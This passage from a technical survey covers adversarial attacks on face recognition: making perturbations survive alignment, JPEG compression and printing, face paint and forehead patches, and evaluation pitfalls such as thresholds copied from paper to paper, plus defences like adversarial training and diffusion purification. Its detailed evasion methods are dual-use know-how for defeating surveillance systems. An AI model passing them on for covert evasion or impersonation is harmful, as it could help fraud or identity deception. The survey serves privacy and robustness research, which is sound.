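min over δ of E_{t∼T} [ L(f(t(x + δ))) ]

E is the average over transformations t drawn from T. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so each step of the search draws one or more transformations at random and uses their gradient. Input diversity, the random resizing and padding described earlier, has the same form, but here T should resemble what will really happen to the picture.

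Parlayıcı and colleagues use the aligned crop in half of the steps, chosen at random, and the whole-image resize in the rest. The detector itself is not part of the gradient. To allow for its errors, they move the landmarks at every step by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. MTCNN and RetinaFace disagree about the landmarks by 3.24 pixels on average. The budget and the attack's own steps stay the same. These are the average success rates on the four standard networks, with each held out in turn:

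| Attack | Whole image | Aligned crop (MTCNN) | Aligned crop (RetinaFace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 54.8% | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| MI-FGSM, alignment in the loss | 68.2% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| SSM-Attack | 92.9% | 86.0% | 84.5% |
| SSM-Attack, random rescaling only | 91.9% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| SSM-Attack, alignment in the loss | 95.9% | 98.2% | 98.1% |

The search used only MTCNN's landmarks, but the gain also appeared with RetinaFace, so it does not depend on that one detector. Random rescaling, which requires no knowledge of the alignment, provided about half of SSM-Attack's gain. The alignment may contribute more than the table suggests, because success was already close to 100%.

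Using the aligned crop at every step is better only if the attacker is sure of the front end. On two newer recognisers, MI-FGSM using only the aligned crop did 12 to 15 points better than with the mixture when tested on aligned crops, but 19 to 35 points worse on whole images. On front ends that the search had not used, the mixture kept at least 87% of its gain with aligned crops of other sizes, and 72% to 78% with a plain detector box.

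### Compression

Many websites compress a picture before anyone can download it. JPEG, the most common format, describes small blocks of the picture as sums of coarse and fine waves. It then rounds the strength c of each wave to a multiple of a step size q:

c → q × round(c/q)

The steps are generally larger for finer waves. If q is 20, a perturbation that raises the strength of a fine wave from 0 to 9 disappears. Parlayıcı and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On whole images, MI-FGSM succeeded 55.9% of the time at JPEG quality 100, 35.5% at quality 50, and 28.7% at quality 30. The success rate of SSM-Attack, which makes smoother changes, fell from 93.2% to 92.0%.

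Rounding hinders the search because its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) applies the real rounding when it computes the loss, but treats rounding as if it changed nothing when it computes the gradient. It also averages over different quality settings. The method is meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face, and its evaluation measures the generator's training loss rather than the quality of the resulting fakes. The paper therefore demonstrates a way to search through JPEG, but doesn't show that the method works against recognisers. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) reports that JPEG at quality 75, or halving the picture's size, is generally enough on its own to weaken this kind of protection.

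*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, describes another approach, which is to place the perturbation in frequency bands that compression preserves. *Protego* (2025) instead computes one flat pattern for each person and warps it to fit the shape of the face in each photograph. Blurring, JPEG compression and resizing left its protection largely unchanged. Its designers credit the warping, which already forces the search to find a pattern that tolerates small changes. Yahn and colleagues found that FaceCloak's resistance to blur, noise and compression varied with both the transformation and the unseen network.

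Extreme compression removes more of the perturbation, but how much depends on the format. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face crops to between 512 and 1,024 bytes. JPEG 2000 removed the most perturbation in nearly every test. The codecs that the researchers trained to preserve identity were generally among the least effective at removing it, and shrinking their files made little difference.

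### Printed, worn and photographed again

A pattern that someone wears has to survive a printer, a moving face, changing light and a camera. Zheng and colleagues modelled these steps for their 2021 forehead sticker:

x_adv = T_B( (1 − M) ∘ x + M ∘ T_A(D(δ)) ) + **v**

Here δ is the sticker. D, a small network trained on a printed colour chart, predicts how the sticker's colours will look after printing and photographing. T_A bends, turns and shifts the sticker, and the mask M places it on the photograph x. T_B then rotates, scales and shifts the whole face and changes its brightness and contrast. The term **v** is camera noise. The search averages the dodging loss over many random draws, including photographs with different expressions. It also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels of the sticker, since a printer and a camera would blur fine detail.

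On ten people, the stickers lowered the average similarity to a reference photograph from 0.92 to 0.31. An earlier sticker attack, AdvHat, lowered it to 0.38. The conditions were mild, with the camera half a metre away and moving no more than five degrees to either side.

Zheng and colleagues also tried weighting the conditions unequally. They gave condition i, with loss Lᵢ, the weight 1 − Lᵢ/λ, and raised λ during the search. At λ = 0.5, a condition with a loss of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.6, while one with a loss of 0.4 gets only 0.2. The search therefore favors the easy conditions at first and gives the harder ones more weight as λ rises. In their comparison on one participant, this method ended at a lower loss than equal weights did. Worst-case weighting for ensembles does the reverse and gives the most weight to the hardest network.

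If the same pattern has to work for anyone, the loss also has to average over people. *CAAP* (2026), an attack on palmprint recognition, states that averaging over inputs makes a patch universal, while averaging over transformations makes it robust to the conditions of capture.

#### Face paint on 20 people

Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested patterns of stripes and chevrons that people can paint on their faces. Each pattern has only a few adjustable numbers, which set its width, angle and colours. The search used gradients to find values that lowered the cosine similarity. The stripes had to be wide enough to paint. Small changes to the finished patterns usually made a difference of less than one percentage point, so the painters did not need to be exact.

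The researchers first had an image generator add the patterns to photographs. They then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five poses and at two distances. One pattern, a set of chevrons, worked best in both tests. The table gives the share of same-person comparisons that some of the ten recognisers got right:

| Recogniser | Generated images, best pattern | Real faces, no paint | Real faces, random pattern | Real faces, best pattern |
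|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 16.2% | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |
| FaceNet (trained on CASIA-WebFace) | 3.5% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | 44.2% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Average of all ten | 26.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

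The pattern itself mattered, since random paint did much less, but its effect was far smaller than in the simulation. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that the simulation generally ranks patterns and recognisers correctly. IResNet100 is a clear exception, as it was among the easiest networks to fool in the generated images and among the hardest on real faces. Part of the gap may come from the good lighting and taking all of a person's photographs on the same day. The paint lowered the similarities, but they started so high that many stayed above the threshold.

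#### A printed forehead patch

GaP, the grey forehead patch that Kaznacheev and colleagues built without gradients, did better on video. Ten people wore a printed copy while walking towards a camera, turning their heads by up to 15 degrees. Depending on the lighting and the set of strangers in the gallery, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames. FaceNet, which the search had not used, misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames.

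The search used only two photographs of the same person and did not average over transformations. The patch may have survived printing because it consists of smooth, symmetrical blobs instead of fine noise.

The result on FaceNet is less impressive than it looks, because pasting a piece of a stranger's forehead over the wearer's fooled FaceNet 68.2% of the time in a digital test on Labeled Faces in the Wild, compared with 86.4% for GaP. The design of the patch mattered far more against ArcFace, which the stranger's forehead fooled only 5.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for GaP. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not film people wearing a blank patch or a stranger's forehead, so the physical test can't separate the effect of the design from that of covering the forehead.

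### What averaging cannot cover

Averaging prepares an image only for conditions that resemble those in T. The designer can include the detectors in use today but not one released next year. Faces are also hard to model. Borsukiewicz and colleagues note that the usual method assumes a flat, rigid sticker, while a face is curved and moves. Wei and colleagues describe one response, Face3DAdv, which renders the face in three dimensions and samples the most critical viewing conditions more often. This makes T more realistic, but the designer still has to decide which conditions to include.

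As with ensembles, an image can have a low average loss and still always fail in some cases. These failures matter little to someone who needs to fool a system once, but someone avoiding recognition has to succeed every time. In the GaP test, ArcFace still identified the wearer in 28% to 37% of frames.

A perturbation that survives the front end may still fail to fool the network. The perturbation computed at 64×64 lost little to alignment, but it fooled the unseen networks only about 35% of the time on aligned crops because too little of it was useful to begin with. Averaging over transformations changes which perturbation reaches the network, but the search still relies on the surrogates to find out its effect. With the same front end, MI-FGSM with alignment in the loss succeeded less often on three newer recognisers than on the four standard ones.

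## Measuring whether an image fools a network

A success rate is the share of altered images that fool a given recogniser. If each photograph xᵢ has a reference photograph rᵢ of the same person, an image counts as a successful dodge when

cos(f(P(xᵢ + δᵢ)), f(P(rᵢ))) < τ

For impersonation, the reference shows the target person and the similarity must exceed τ. The tester chooses the recogniser f, the front end P, the reference and the threshold τ, and any of these can change the result by tens of percentage points. Smaller conventions also affect the result. For example, Parlayıcı and colleagues count a photograph as a successful dodge if the detector finds no face in it, because the system then has nothing to match.

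### Threshold and recogniser

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, ran twelve published methods on 99,928 photographs of 2,069 people. They compared each altered photograph with its own original, using ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace together, and set the thresholds on three million pairs of different people. These are some of the dodging rates:

| Method | FAR 1% (τ = 0.172) | FAR 0.1% (τ = 0.247) | FAR 0.01% (τ = 0.316) |
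|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 85.6% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| CIAGAN (replaces the face) | 83.9% | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| Chameleon | 18.8% | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% |
| DiffAM | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

A lower FAR requires a higher threshold, which makes dodging easier. Chameleon's dodging rate nearly doubles across the table, although its images stay the same. The rate also depends on the recogniser. At a FAR of 1%, TIP-IM dodged ArcFace 93.0% of the time and AdaFace 75.9% of the time.

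DiffAM's result is the most striking, because Kwon and Zhang had measured a dodging rate of 48.8% for it, also at a FAR of 1%. Wei and colleagues attribute the weak result to DiffAM's training against four older networks, because the makeup transfers imperfectly to newer ones. But Kwon and Zhang also used a different photograph of the subject as the reference, which makes dodging easier.

### Reference, gallery and rank

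Parlayıcı and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference photograph matters, using 142 people from CelebA-HQ who each had one to nine other photographs. On aligned crops, images altered with MI-FGSM failed to match the original 37.2% of the time and matched none of the person's other photographs 64.6% of the time. Ordinary differences between photographs may account for part of the second rate, so it needs a baseline like the 12.4% that Kwon and Zhang measured for unaltered photographs.

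Comparing an image with several photographs also requires a higher threshold. If a stranger has a 1% chance of matching each of nine photographs, and the nine comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Photographs of one person are not independent, so the true chance is lower, though still above 1%. To keep the FAR at 1% on whole images, Parlayıcı and colleagues had to raise IR152's threshold from 0.228 for one photograph to 0.322 for nine. Searching a whole gallery has the same effect. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that the best similarity to a stranger in the gallery tends to be higher than the similarity in a single comparison.

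As more people are enrolled in a gallery, the highest score for a stranger rises while scores for the right person hardly change, according to research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026). The number of people in the subject's own demographic group matters most. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate but has little effect on searches for women.

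A large gallery helps someone dodge a ranked search but not a fixed threshold, since the subject's own similarity stays the same. A ranked search also returns a top candidate even when the right person isn't in the gallery. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tries to detect such cases. Results also depend on how many ranks count. When Yahn and colleagues required the subject to stay out of the top five instead of only the top place, FaceCloak's average on Privacy-Commons fell from 85.4% to 79.3%.

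The tester must also decide whether to protect the probe, because someone searching for a person may start from a protected photograph found online. *Protego* tested this case by measuring recall, the share of a person's photographs that a search retrieves. Recall was 71.7% without protection and 18.1% with it. When the researchers removed the part of the loss that makes protected photographs differ from each other, recall rose to 78.5%, higher than with no protection, because the network found the protected photographs similar to one another even though they no longer resembled the person.

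### Leave-one-out testing

Most papers on protecting photographs use leave-one-out testing on IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. The attack uses three networks as surrogates, and the fourth is the target. The tester repeats this until each network has been the target once, then averages the four rates. A test on 1,000 photographs therefore requires 4,000 altered images.

This keeps the target network's gradients out of the search, but a designer can still tune the attack to all four networks. The average can also hide a weak result on one network. In Yahn and colleagues' version of the test, FaceCloak averaged 82.9%, but it scored 97.5% on MobileFace and 65.5% on FaceNet.

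Using the same four networks doesn't make two papers comparable either. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the papers on Adv-CPG and DiffAM both report results for the makeup method AMT-GAN, on the same dataset and with the same stated thresholds. One gives 35.1%, 77.0%, 16.6% and 50.7% on the four networks, and the other gives 12.1%, 53.3%, 4.9% and 48.0%. Neither paper documents the choice that explains the gap. Yahn and colleagues' comparison table uses the lower set, so AMT-GAN averages about 30% there instead of 45%.

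### Thresholds copied from paper to paper

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen methods published from 2021 to 2026 had been evaluated. They read the released evaluation scripts, but three methods had none, so for those they used the attack code or the paper. Only TIP-IM, one of the two oldest methods, aligned the face before scoring it. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph or cropped it to a face detector's bounding box.

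Ten of the thirteen nevertheless used the same four thresholds. The earliest copy the researchers could date is in Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021, and papers were still copying the numbers in 2025. No paper that used them explains how they were chosen.

To check these thresholds, Parlayıcı and colleagues took 500 unaltered photographs of different people, which form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. They then set each recogniser's threshold to a FAR of 1%, once with aligned crops and once with whole images:

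| Recogniser | Inherited threshold | Correct for aligned crops | Correct for whole images | Actual FAR, aligned crops | Actual FAR, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The inherited thresholds roughly suit aligned crops. On whole images they accept 2.3% to 5.4% of pairs of different people as matches, instead of 1%, because shared framing and similar backgrounds make the network rate the photographs as more similar. The 500 photographs had no identity labels, so a few pairs could have shown the same person. A repeat with 500 labelled people gave the same pattern, with false-accept rates of 1.5% to 8.9% on whole images and 0.5% to 2.0% on aligned crops.

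### One error, two opposite effects

A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. For MobileFace on whole images, the inherited threshold is 0.302, but the correct one for a FAR of 1% is 0.402. If an altered photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to its subject, the test records a match and the dodge fails, although it would succeed at the correct threshold. If 0.35 is instead the similarity to a target person, the test records a successful impersonation that the correct threshold would reject.

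The error affects every image whose similarity falls between the two thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM themselves and scored them on whole images. With correct thresholds, AMT-GAN's impersonation success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%, and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%.

With the wrong thresholds, a realistic front end seemed to weaken dodging attacks less than it did. Switching from whole images to aligned crops seemed to lower MI-FGSM's score by 19.3 points under the inherited thresholds. The correct thresholds raised its whole-image score, and the drop grew to 30.5 points. For SSM-Attack, the drop grew from 3.2 points to 6.9.

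For impersonation, AMT-GAN had seemed to lose 12.8 points on aligned crops, but with correct thresholds it lost 1.3, too little to distinguish from zero. DiffAM gained 8.1 points, mostly on MobileFace. The evidence that whole-image tests overstate success by skipping alignment therefore applies to dodging. The main problem for impersonation, which many of the field's headline figures measure, is the threshold.

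### Measuring the change without a threshold

The difference between two success rates is a poor measure of how much a front end weakens an attack, because it depends on how many images lie close to the threshold. Suppose a new front end raises every image's similarity to its subject by 0.04 and the threshold stays fixed. Only images that were less than 0.04 below the threshold change from success to failure. The success rate therefore changes little if the attack rarely worked, since few images were below the threshold, or if it nearly always worked, since most were far below it.

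The budget test of MI-FGSM described earlier shows this pattern. The last row of the table gives the paired cosine shift, the measure that Parlayıcı and colleagues propose instead:

| Budget | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 21/255 | 26/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on whole images | 3.2% | 25.2% | 59.6% | 84.5% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Change on aligned crops, in points | −2.7 | −11.0 | −22.2 | −20.1 | −10.7 | −5.2 |
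| Paired cosine shift | −0.030 | −0.037 | −0.037 | −0.034 | −0.032 | −0.028 |

The front end shifts the cosine by about the same amount at every budget, with the largest shift only 1.34 times the smallest. The change in success rate varies much more across budgets, by a factor of 8.2.

To derive the shift, let c be the similarity between an altered photograph and its original. The margin of a dodge is m = τ − c, which is positive when the dodge succeeds. Moving from whole images to aligned crops changes the margin by

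m_aligned − m_whole = (τ_aligned − τ_whole) − (c_aligned − c_whole)

An unaltered photograph has c = 1 with both front ends, so its margin changes by τ_aligned − τ_whole. That part has nothing to do with the attack. Subtracting it leaves

Δcos = c_whole − c_aligned

Subtracting the change in threshold from the change in margin leaves a shift that depends only on the two similarities. For example, suppose the similarity is 0.15 on the whole image, with a threshold of 0.20, and 0.25 on the aligned crop, with a threshold of 0.18. The margin, which is the threshold minus the similarity, falls from 0.05 to −0.07, a change of −0.12. The lower threshold accounts for −0.02 of this, and the remaining −0.10 is the shift, 0.15 − 0.25. A negative shift means that the whole-image test overstated the protection.

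The formula is this simple only because the reference is the original photograph. The similarity between an unaltered photograph and other photographs of the same person is below 1 and can also depend on the front end. The shift doesn't show how many people a system would recognise, because that count requires a threshold and a gallery. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore report both measures.

### How the ranking of attacks changed

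The disadvantage that whole-image tests give TIP-IM also changes its rank. Parlayıcı and colleagues compared it with MI-FGSM and two relatives, TI-FGSM (with gradient smoothing) and DI-FGSM (with random resizing):

| Attack | Whole images | Aligned crops |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TIP-IM | 17.8% | 42.9% |

On whole images TIP-IM came last by 42.4 points, but on aligned crops it overtook MI-FGSM, with a smaller budget than the other attacks (12/255 rather than 16/255) and twice as many steps. When the researchers gave all four attacks the same budget and number of steps, TIP-IM's cosine shift was +0.184 and the others' were between −0.046 and +0.006. The amount of computation still differed, because TIP-IM tries ten candidate targets at each step. The researchers' version also chooses targets and surrogates differently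 from the published one, so its absolute success rate isn't comparable with the original paper's.

### Three networks that no attack had used

The four standard networks date from 2016 to 2019. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore scored the same images on three newer recognisers: a ResNet-50 and a small MobileFaceNet trained on WebFace600K, and a ResNet-100 trained on Glint360K. None had served as a surrogate. The success rates are averages over the three, with thresholds set separately for each network and front end at a FAR of 1%:

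| Attack | Whole images | Aligned crops | Shift, ResNet-50 | Shift, MobileFaceNet | Shift, ResNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.9% | 1.9% | −0.250 | −0.211 | −0.256 |
| MI-FGSM, alignment in the loss | 56.8% | 47.3% | −0.024 | +0.027 | −0.030 |
| SSM-Attack | 75.5% | 35.1% | −0.153 | −0.098 | −0.176 |
| SSM-Attack, alignment in the loss | 93.0% | 83.9% | −0.052 | +0.050 | −0.091 |

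With a realistic front end, plain MI-FGSM almost never worked. SSM-Attack's success rate fell by more than half, although it had fallen by only 6.9 points on the four standard networks. Including alignment in the loss function recovered most of the difference, but the amount recovered varied by network.

Results differed greatly between the networks, though the averages don't show this. In a separate scoring on aligned crops, with slightly different thresholds, SSM-Attack without alignment dodged the MobileFaceNet 73.1% of the time, the ResNet-50 25.8% and the ResNet-100 20.5%.

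Parlayıcı and colleagues calculate that SSM-Attack's average cosine shift is 10.7 times as large on the newer networks as on the standard four. This ratio exaggerates the contrast because the positive shift on MobileFace nearly cancels the negative shifts on the other three standard networks. Without MobileFace, the ratio is about 2.3. The researchers call MobileFace an unresolved exception because differences in how it scores strangers explain only about half of its unusual behaviour with ordinary attacks.

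A further experiment separated the effect of the front end from that of old surrogates. The researchers computed MI-FGSM images on the four standard networks, with or without the newer ResNet-50 as a fifth surrogate, and tested them on aligned crops with the ResNet-100:

| Front end in the loss | Four older surrogates | With the newer ResNet-50 added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 6.0% | 23.0% |
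| Aligned crop | 75.3% | 92.0% |

Correcting the front end helped far more than adding a modern surrogate, but doing both worked best. In this comparison, the attacker knew exactly which front end the test would use.

### Two commercial services

Parlayıcı and colleagues also submitted about 100 photographs to each of two commercial face comparison services. They tried MI-FGSM and SSM-Attack, each with and without alignment in the loss. Laboratory tests on whole images differed from the services' results by 31.7 and 48.2 points on average, while tests on aligned crops differed by 7.2 and 23.8. The aligned versions of the attacks dodged more often on both services. This comparison between attack versions uses the same photographs, so it is firmer evidence than the gap between laboratory and service results, which also includes the effect of an unknown recogniser.

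An attack's success rate can mean little without a well-defined threshold. One service scores similarity from 0 to 100, and none of 300 pairs of different people scored above 10. Every threshold from 10 to 90 therefore produced no false accepts, but the strongest attack's success rate rose from 21% to 78% across that range. Zero false accepts in 300 pairs is also compatible with a true false-accept rate of up to 1.2%.

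The researchers also acknowledge that their gallery test used at most nine photographs of one person, so it doesn't cover searches among many people. They note that they ran many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, but the effects they rely on are far too large for this to matter.

### What to ask of a claimed success rate

- At what FAR did the testers set the threshold, and with which front end? On the three newer networks, a threshold that gave 1% false accepts on aligned crops gave 2.6% to 8.9% on crops to a detector's box.
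- Which networks supplied the gradients, and which ones guided the design? A network is a fair test only if it did neither.
- What was the reference, and how often did unaltered photographs fail to match it?
- Is the rate per photograph or per person? If each photograph dodges 90% of the time and the outcomes are independent, all of a person's 20 photographs dodge only 12% of the time.
- How many photographs were there? With 100, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Repeating one of Parlayıcı and colleagues' experiments on different hardware also moved success rates by up to 6.3 points.
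- Has anyone else obtained the figure? DiffAM's paper reports 75.8% for impersonation. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran its released code with the inherited thresholds and got 31.6%. Averaging over five makeup styles, as the paper had done, closed only 15% of the gap.

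## Networks that are hard to fool

The "strongest" recogniser can mean the one that makes the fewest errors on ordinary photographs, or the one that needs the largest change to an image before it gives a wrong answer. NIST's rankings measure only the first.

### Do accurate recognisers resist attack?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, measured both qualities on 15 recognisers of the time. For pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, they searched with each network's own gradients for the smallest budget that reversed its decision. These are some of the median budgets, in levels on the 0–255 scale, for a search of 20 sign steps:

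| Recogniser | Accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| MobileFace | 99.5% | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| IResNet-50, ordinary classification loss | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| IResNet-50, CosFace loss | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that better accuracy does not substantially improve robustness. In their figures, however, the correlation between accuracy and the dodging budget across all 15 networks is about 0.7, and for impersonation it is about 0.3. Larger networks tended to be harder to fool, which may explain part of the correlation. Even the most resistant network was fooled by a change of less than two levels, under a quarter of an 8/255 budget.

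A network that resists images computed on other networks can still be easy to fool with its own gradients. FaceNet was often the hardest of the four standard networks to fool by transfer, yet a search with its own gradients needed only 1.17 levels. Plain MI-FGSM almost never fooled the three newer recognisers on aligned crops, but that result doesn't show how they would fare against a search that used their own gradients.

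Some accurate networks were also easy to fool in newer tests. Shapira and colleagues tested seven networks against BoundStyle, their latent-space attack. Three of the networks matched all 156 unaltered pairs of photographs from the VGG-Face collection. After the largest edits, a Swin transformer still matched 45.5% of the pairs, a ResNet 34.6% and a RepVGG 32.0%. MobileFace, the least accurate of the seven at 97.4%, matched 38.5%.

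People also find it much harder to match faces after edits that large. With edits half the size, the Swin transformer matched 80.8% of the pairs and the other three networks matched 71% to 72%. The transformer may be more robust, but each rate has a margin of error of about 7 points because there were so few pairs.

### Training against the worst perturbation

Yang and colleagues applied adversarial training, the nested problem of Mądry and colleagues, to recognisers. Their version, PGD-AT, uses the classification loss of ordinary training and repeats two steps, an inner search and an outer update:

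1. Hold the weights fixed and take nine sign steps of one level each to raise the loss, with a budget of 8/255.
2. Hold the altered photographs fixed and adjust the weights and the class vectors to lower the loss on them.

The nine extra gradients make each update about ten times as expensive as in ordinary training. Yang and colleagues also tried TRADES, which trains on clean photographs and penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the clean and altered versions. The table gives the median change needed for dodging, as a limit on every pixel value and, in a separate search, as a root-mean-square change:

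| Training | Accuracy | Limit on every value | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 1.06–1.78 | 0.58–0.91 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 10.34 | 2.37 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 2.70 |
| PGD-AT with the ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 2.16 |

Adversarial training raised the perturbation budget needed to fool the network at least fivefold. A budget of 8/255 was then too small for most pairs, but the 16/255 used in many tests was still enough for more than half of them. The training also greatly reduced accuracy. A network with 91.3% accuracy makes about twenty times as many errors as one with 99.6%. The training helped less against perturbations limited by their root-mean-square size, because it had used only perturbations with a limit on each value.

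*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) reports results for one adversarially trained recogniser, a competition entry. Its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was 39.2% on unaltered photographs. A gradient attack raised this only to 39.7%, but the network could barely recognise faces even without the attack.

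#### Triplets in place of class labels

StyleAT, the defence that Shapira and colleagues propose, trains on similarities directly. It applies a triplet loss like FaceNet's to the altered image:

[cos(f(x + δ), f(x_n)) − cos(f(x + δ), f(x_p)) + μ]₊

The photograph x_p shows the same person as x, and x_n shows the other person in the batch who looks most similar to the altered image. The margin is μ.

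StyleAT adds up three such losses. One uses clean photographs, to preserve accuracy. Another uses BoundStyle edits, which the inner search finds in 3 steps where the full attack takes 30. The third adds pixel noise to those edits, with two sign steps and a budget of 24/255. The researchers fine-tuned recognisers that were already accurate, which took up to four days on eight graphics cards. These are the shares of 216 pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild that a ResNet still matched when the attacks used its own gradients:

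| Training | Unaltered | BoundStyle, medium edits | BoundStyle, largest edits | DiffPrivate, largest edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 33.8% |
| Against adversarial patches (DOA) | 99.1% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 42.6% |
| StyleAT | 99.5% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 47.2% |

StyleAT did not reduce accuracy here, although the rise from 99.1% to 99.5% represents only one more correct pair. It also helped against DiffPrivate, which the training had not used. On VGG-Face, however, the rate after BoundStyle's largest edits rose only from 34.6% to 35.3%.

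Training a network against one kind of change can do little or nothing to protect it against another. DOA, which trains on patches, made the ResNet slightly easier to fool with BoundStyle. Training on pixel noise alone improved results against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed results against BoundStyle by only about one point in either direction.

The measured gain also depends on which network's gradients the attack uses. A RepVGG with ordinary training matched 38.0% of pairs after DiffPrivate's largest edits. The version hardened with StyleAT matched 88.9% when the attack used the undefended network's gradients, but only 50.0% when it used the hardened network's. Most of the apparent protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing the hardened network's weights.

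### Cleaning the photograph first

Purification leaves the recogniser alone and puts a cleaning step D in front of it, so that the system computes f(D(x)). D can be a simple blur or a network trained to restore damaged pictures. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes DiffPure as the standard version built on a diffusion model. DiffPure adds random noise to the picture and then lets the model remove it:

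1. Mix the picture with noise: x_t = √a x + √(1 − a) **n**, where **n** is random and a lies between 0 and 1.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from x_t back to a clean picture.

A smaller a hides the perturbation better, because it makes the noisy versions of the altered and original pictures harder to tell apart. It also removes more of the detail that identifies the person, which the diffusion model then replaces with generated detail.

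In Shapira and colleagues' tests, which computed attacks on an undefended ResNet, DiffPure raised the share of matched pairs by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BoundStyle. BoundStyle changes features such as age and pose, which a denoiser would not be expected to remove as noise.

Tremoço and colleagues' competition tested two purifiers against gradient attacks computed on ArcFace and two simpler manipulations. A Gaussian blur in front of FaceNet beat a restoration network in front of an IR-SE50. The organisers credit the blur, but the winning system also had a much lower error rate on clean photographs (4.1% against 12.9%), and FaceNet often resists images computed on other networks. The restoration network did better on one gradient attack, PI-FGSM, letting through 27.6% of dodging images, compared with 40.6% for the blur. Neither system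 handled crude changes well. Altering the highest bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible marks, dodged them 99.95% and 81.8% of the time respectively.

#### Searching through the purifier

An attacker who knows about the purifier can include it in the loss, just as a careful attacker includes the front end:

min over δ of E_**n** [ cos(f(D(x + δ, **n**)), **r**) ]

The search averages over the purifier's random noise, so it looks for changes that still work after cleaning. RobFR showed early on how much the choice of attack matters. With JPEG compression as the defense, the ordinary sign search needed a root-mean-square change of 1.36 levels for dodging, roughly double what it needed without compression. A stronger search needed only 0.75, no more than on several undefended networks.

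Diffusion models make the search computationally demanding because backpropagation has to pass through every denoising step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking just five steps of a 2-gigabyte model took up to 25 gigabytes of memory. The gradients can also vanish or explode. Many evaluations therefore use approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) states that these approximations can make a purifier look stronger than it is. MEFA saves selected intermediate results and recomputes the rest, so it obtains exact gradients without needing more memory as the number of steps grows.

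The exact search is already practical when the purifier is short enough. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked an image classifier behind a purifier with nine diffusion steps. The experiment began with 64 images that the system classified correctly. After 100 steps of PGD, the estimated worst-case accuracy was nine of the 64 images, or 14.1%. The purifier's randomness may account for some of the errors, since its output varied widely for the same input. The experiment took two days on two data-centre graphics cards.

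Attackers can also try to get past a purifier by keeping the perturbation natural from the start. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* lists an attack that runs a diffusion model after every PGD step to pull the image back towards ordinary photographs. Changes that survive this process should also be more likely to survive a purifier.

#### Purification inside the attacker's own generator

Diffusion models can also undo an attack that uses one to edit the face. The generator tends to treat small adversarial changes to the latent as noise and remove them while it draws the picture. Salar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, address this problem in an impersonation method based on Stable Diffusion. Their procedure has three stages:

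1. Run the generator backwards to find noisy latents that reproduce the photograph.
2. Adjust the generator's "unconditional embeddings", the inputs that normally stand for an empty text prompt, until denoising reproduces the photograph's latents closely. There is a separate embedding for each step.
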